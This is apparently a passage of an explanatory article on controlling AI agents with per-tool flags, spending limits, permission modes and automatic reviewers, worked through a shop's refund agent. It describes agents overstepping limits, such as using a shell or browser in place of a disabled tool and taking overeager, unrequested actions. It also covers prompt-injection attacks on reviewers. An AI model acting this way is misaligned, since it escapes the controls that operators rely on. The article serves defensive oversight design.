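The main advantage of per-tool flags is that they limit the damage from mistakes. If the agent gets every refund wrong for a week, the shop loses about 1,400 euros when refunds are on for 1 percent of accounts and 140,000 euros when they are on for everyone. The shop can start with staff or long-standing customers, and if complaints rise after a single change, it knows to suspect that change. It can then turn refunds off within seconds and leave the agent drafting replies. AWS rates the risk of running an agent without such switches as medium.

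Flags also leave a record of which accounts had which capability and when. Investigators can read this record alongside the agent's logs. When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual, OpenAI uses an AI triage agent to read the Codex logs, including the user's request, the tool calls and the approval decisions. This helps its security team tell a harmless mistake from something serious.

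### A shell can do the work of many tools

A shell, which runs commands on a computer, can edit files and, if it has a network connection, open web pages and send email, even when the flags for those tools are off. A list of flags obscures this because it makes the tools look separate and similarly powerful.

Let R(t) be the set of things an agent can do with tool t. Turning t off takes away only

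R(t) − ⋃ R(u), over every other tool u that is still on

Turning off an agent's web tool doesn't limit what the agent can do if its shell can do everything the web tool can. Wang and Sengupta's coding agent has flags for editing files and fetching web pages, but it also has a shell. In the agent's "workspace-write" mode, the shell can change the project's files even when the file-editing flag is off.

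A browser can be just as broad. If the support agent's browser is logged in to the payment company's website, the agent can issue a refund by clicking the button an employee would use. The tool gateway would record only a visit to a web page.

Users often grant overly broad permissions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allow any command and another 43 percent who allow a programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that begins with "python". One person's settings let Codex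 start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

The best reply is to limit what a tool can reach, whatever the tool is called. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands, and any scripts or programs they start, in a sandbox that has no network access by default. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and rules that allow any Python command are set aside. Anthropic's documentation says the reviewer also blocks an agent from changing a production feature flag by default, because an agent with a shell may be able to reach the flag platform.

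The shop can avoid most of the problem because its agent needs neither a shell nor a browser. Staff wanted web access so that the agent could track parcels, which it could do with a tool that takes a parcel number and returns a status and a date.

### Emails and payments that have already gone

Turning refunds off does not reverse the refunds already paid. *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, says merchants cannot cancel a refund. Checkout.com may be able to reverse it once it clears, and otherwise the merchant can charge the customer's card again. According to a 2024 version of Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, merchants could cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand on Stripe's dashboard. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* says a merchant can cancel a refund sent through an emailed link only until the customer enters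 her bank details.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and judged 0.8 percent of them irreversible. At the company with 10,000 open sessions, that share would be 320 irreversible actions a minute. If servers checked a kill switch every 60 seconds, about 160 of those actions would run after it was flipped. The share is probably higher for a support agent, since much of its work is sending messages and paying refunds.

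A delay makes some of these actions reversible. Suppose the shop's 500 daily refunds are spread over ten hours, and an employee notices a fraud 40 minutes after it starts. Even at the normal rate, about 33 refunds have gone out by then. If the gateway holds each refund for an hour and checks the flag again before releasing it, all 33 are still waiting, and turning off the flag stops them. Most customers would hardly notice an extra hour, because card refunds usually take days to arrive. The shop should send the confirmation email only after the gateway releases the money.

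The delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. A subtle fault could go unnoticed for weeks, so the shop also needs limits on how much the agent can pay out.

### Limits on amount, rate and purpose

A true-or-false flag doesn't limit the size or number of refunds. The simplest addition is a cap on the amount each call can refund. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may issue refunds, and only for "$500 or less". The sample rule requires the amount to be below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is a safe one, but it shows why the shop should test each limit at its boundary.

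Xebia, a consultancy, splits one expense-approval tool into three: one for amounts under $50, one for $50 to $200, and one for amounts above $200. An operator can then turn on small approvals and leave the others off, which gives graded control with ordinary on/off switches. The gateway still has to check the amount, because the model might call the under-$50 tool with a larger one.

A ceiling on each call doesn't limit the total. If the ceiling is 20 euros, the agent can pay 100 euros in five refunds. Cedar judges each request by itself, so it cannot prevent this. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier calls in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for a tool that transfers money, and most of them would suit refunds:

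| Limit | AWS's example | Possible use at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Refuse a transfer that brings the last five minutes' total to 3,000 | Cap the refunds in one conversation |
| Rate | Allow three transfers in five minutes | Stop an agent that keeps retrying |
| Cool-down | Wait a minute after each completed transfer | Give the payment system time to report a result |
| One-use approval | Require a new approval after each transfer | Prevent one approval from covering two refunds |
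| Mutual exclusion | After one of two actions, block the other for two minutes | Block email after the agent reads a web page |
| Known recipient | Transfer only to an account the agent has looked up | Refund only an order the agent has looked up |

For the web page rule, the shop would need a much longer window than two minutes, since the page's text stays in the conversation.

A limit on a running total can also fail when calls arrive together. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

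These totals cover only one session. AWS warns that a caller who controls the session's identifier can reset the count by starting a new session. At the shop, a cap of 100 euros per conversation would let a customer collect 1,000 euros in ten conversations. The shop therefore needs running totals for each customer and for the whole business, in a database shared by all sessions.

Cedar Analysis does not work on rules about history, so the shop should send every edit to such a rule for review, even one that seems to make the rule stricter.

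Limiting the purpose of a tool call is harder than limiting the amount it spends, because a 40-euro refund for a broken lamp and one for an invented complaint can involve identical calls. In an example by Jin and colleagues, a support agent may draft freely but can send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that confidence figure with the tool call, so if a customer deceives the model, a wrong reply may well pass the check. The paper includes no measurements of how well its controls work.

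A separate model can do better because its job is not to finish the task. Codex's Auto-review assesses actions by what the user wanted and what harm they might do. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, it rejected 90.3 percent of overeager actions, such as unrequested data transfers, and 99.3 percent of prompt-injection attacks in three categories. They say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security, since testers found ways to mislead it. A model reviewing refunds would have another problem, because it usually gets the same customer's story as the agent.

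### Approvals are weak evidence

When the shop turns on automatic refunds, the flag's history shows that somebody decided to trust the agent, but not whether they had good reason to. An obvious source of evidence is the period when employees had to approve each refund. If they approved nearly all of them, the agent would seem ready to issue refunds without approval.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are a reason for caution. Users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. To find out how carefully people read them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. Testers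 caught only six of those 116, so 110 would have got past both.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the shop's employees might do better. But if 5 percent of the agent's proposed refunds were wrong and employees noticed 13.6 percent of those, they would reject about 0.7 percent of all proposals, and the agent's error rate would appear to be about one-seventh of what it is.

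The shop can measure how many errors employees catch by planting refunds it knows to be wrong. If employees catch 30 of 50 planted errors and reject 3 percent of real proposals as wrong, the true error rate is probably closer to 5 percent. Showing an employee the complaint, the photo and the proposed reply together may also help. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. This is only weak evidence that people examine plans more closely, because plans also leave more room for differences of taste.

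The flag's entry can then record how many refunds employees checked, how many planted errors they caught, the estimated error rate, and the model and prompt in use. Anyone asked to extend the permission could use this evidence to decide.

None of these studies compares agents that received their tools flag by flag with agents that received them all at once, and there may be no such published comparison. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it compared two ways of approving actions. If serious mistakes affected one account in 1,000 when a company released every tool at once, and half as many when it used flags, a proper trial would need about 47,000 accounts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The case for flags in agents therefore rests mainly on experience with ordinary software and on reasoning about how agents work.

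### Permission modes

Coding agents usually group permissions into a few modes, which are easier to understand than dozens of separate flags. Codex has two settings. Its sandbox mode determines what commands can reach, and its approval policy determines when the agent has to ask. Claude Code and Agentao, the software by Jin and colleagues, each offer a single list of modes. They correspond roughly as follows:

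| What the agent may do without asking a person | Claude Code | Codex | Agentao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and plan | Plan | Read-only sandbox | Read-only or plan |
| Edit files in the project | Accept edits | Workspace-write sandbox | Workspace-write |
| Go further if a second model agrees | Auto | Auto-review | None |
| Nearly everything | Bypass permissions | Full access | Full access, with some checks |

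Claude Code also has a manual mode, which asks before most actions, and a "don't ask" mode, which refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. Anthropic's study of autonomy cites a more general scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, with five levels in which the user's role ranges from operator to observer.

A company can test four modes much more thoroughly than 32 combinations of flags. But a mode grants several powers together, and people who need one may accept the rest. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with constant prompts is one reason Codex users switch to full access.

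Automatic review is meant to remove that reason. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so it stopped to ask a person only three times, when in manual mode it would have asked 720 times.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. People may use the two modes for different work, which could explain part of the gap.

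The meaning of a mode can change while people are using it. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that Codex has retired an approval policy called "untrusted", under which it asked before every change. Under the replacement, "on-request", Codex asks only before going beyond its sandbox. Users who make the recommended switch will no longer review edits inside the sandbox unless they add their own rules.

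People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users, so they were still watching it. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

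This trend doesn't show that the agent deserved the extra freedom. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people finding the setting they had always wanted. People who disliked the agent's work also probably stopped using it before their 750th session. Since August 2026, many users have not had to choose, because Anthropic has made auto mode the default, first on most individual and team plans and later on the rest.

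Modes and flags work well together. In Claude Code, the mode sets a baseline, and a rule that denies a tool applies in every mode, including bypass. Anthropic can also turn off auto mode remotely, which gives it a kill switch for a whole level of autonomy. The shop could likewise define a few tested levels for its agent and keep a separate switch for each capability.

### From drafting to refunds in six steps

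Suppose the shop's agent so far only drafts replies, and the shop wants it to pay small refunds by itself. Each step in this plan adds to the one before:

| Step | New power | Limits | If the gateway cannot read the setting | Ends unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer records | Only the customer in the conversation | Staff look up the order | After 6 months |
| 2 | Check a parcel's status | Returns only a status and a date | Staff check the parcel | After 6 months |
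| 3 | Send email | To the address on the account, after a ten-minute hold | The reply waits for an employee | After 90 days |
| 4 | Issue refunds that an employee has approved | 100 euros per order | The case joins the staff queue | After 90 days |
| 5 | Issue small refunds alone, for 10 percent of accounts | 20 euros per order, 500 euros a day in total | An employee approves every refund | After 30 days |
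| 6 | Issue refunds alone, for all accounts | 50 euros per order, 12,000 euros a day in total | An employee approves every refund | After 90 days |

The gateway uses a recent saved value before it applies these fallbacks. If it can't read the day's running total, it should assume the agent has reached the limit. When step 5 or 6 expires, the agent returns to step 4, so customers still get their refunds. A new model or a substantial prompt change also returns the agent to step 4 until the shop repeats the tests. The authorization policy sets the outer limits throughout, so no flag can raise a refund above 100 euros.

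The web browsing flag stays off because browsing would be dangerous alongside access to records and email, and the parcel tool makes it unnecessary. The gateway should also block the agent from changing a customer's email address or payment card in any state where it can send email or issue refunds. Otherwise an attacker could use a hostile message to change where the money goes and then request a refund.

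Even so, steps 5 and 6 violate a strict reading of Meta's Rule of Two, because the agent reads customers' messages and moves money without a person's approval. The shop is relying on the narrow limits in place of that approval. Someone responsible for payments should make that decision openly before step 5.

In steps 1 and 2, an employee is in charge of every reply. The main remaining risk is that the employee won't read the drafts carefully. The shop should plant errors in some drafts, such as a wrong delivery date, and move on only when staff reliably catch them.

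Step 3 controls who receives an email but not what it promises, so the shop should read 300 sent messages before giving email to everyone. If none contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1 percent, but at 1,000 emails a day that could still mean up to ten a day.

**Step 4** produces the evidence for automatic refunds, so the quality of the approvals matters most here. Employees will get tired if they handle all 500 refunds a day. The shop could limit each person to short sessions and put the planted errors near the end, where Anthropic's testers did worst. This step doesn't guard against an error that looks reasonable to both the agent and the employee.

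**Step 5** is the first in which the agent spends money on its own judgement. Suppose 200 of the 500 daily refunds are for 20 euros or less and average 12 euros. If the trial covers 10 percent of accounts, the agent would pay about 20 refunds a day, totalling 240 euros. An employee checks each one the next morning, and after 15 days the shop has its 300 cases. The daily limit caps losses over those 15 days at 7,500 euros. The trial is too short to show what happens once dishonest customers learn that small claims succeed.

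**Step 6** includes everyone else. Suppose 350 of the day's refunds are for 50 euros or less and total 8,750 euros. The 12,000-euro limit leaves room for busy days, but on an ordinary day it also allows up to 3,250 euros of false claims. If each claim is plausible and comes from a different account, every call will satisfy the flag, the ceiling and the authorization policy. The shop is most likely to notice the false claims if it keeps checking a random sample of paid refunds and watches whether new accounts claim more often than old ones.
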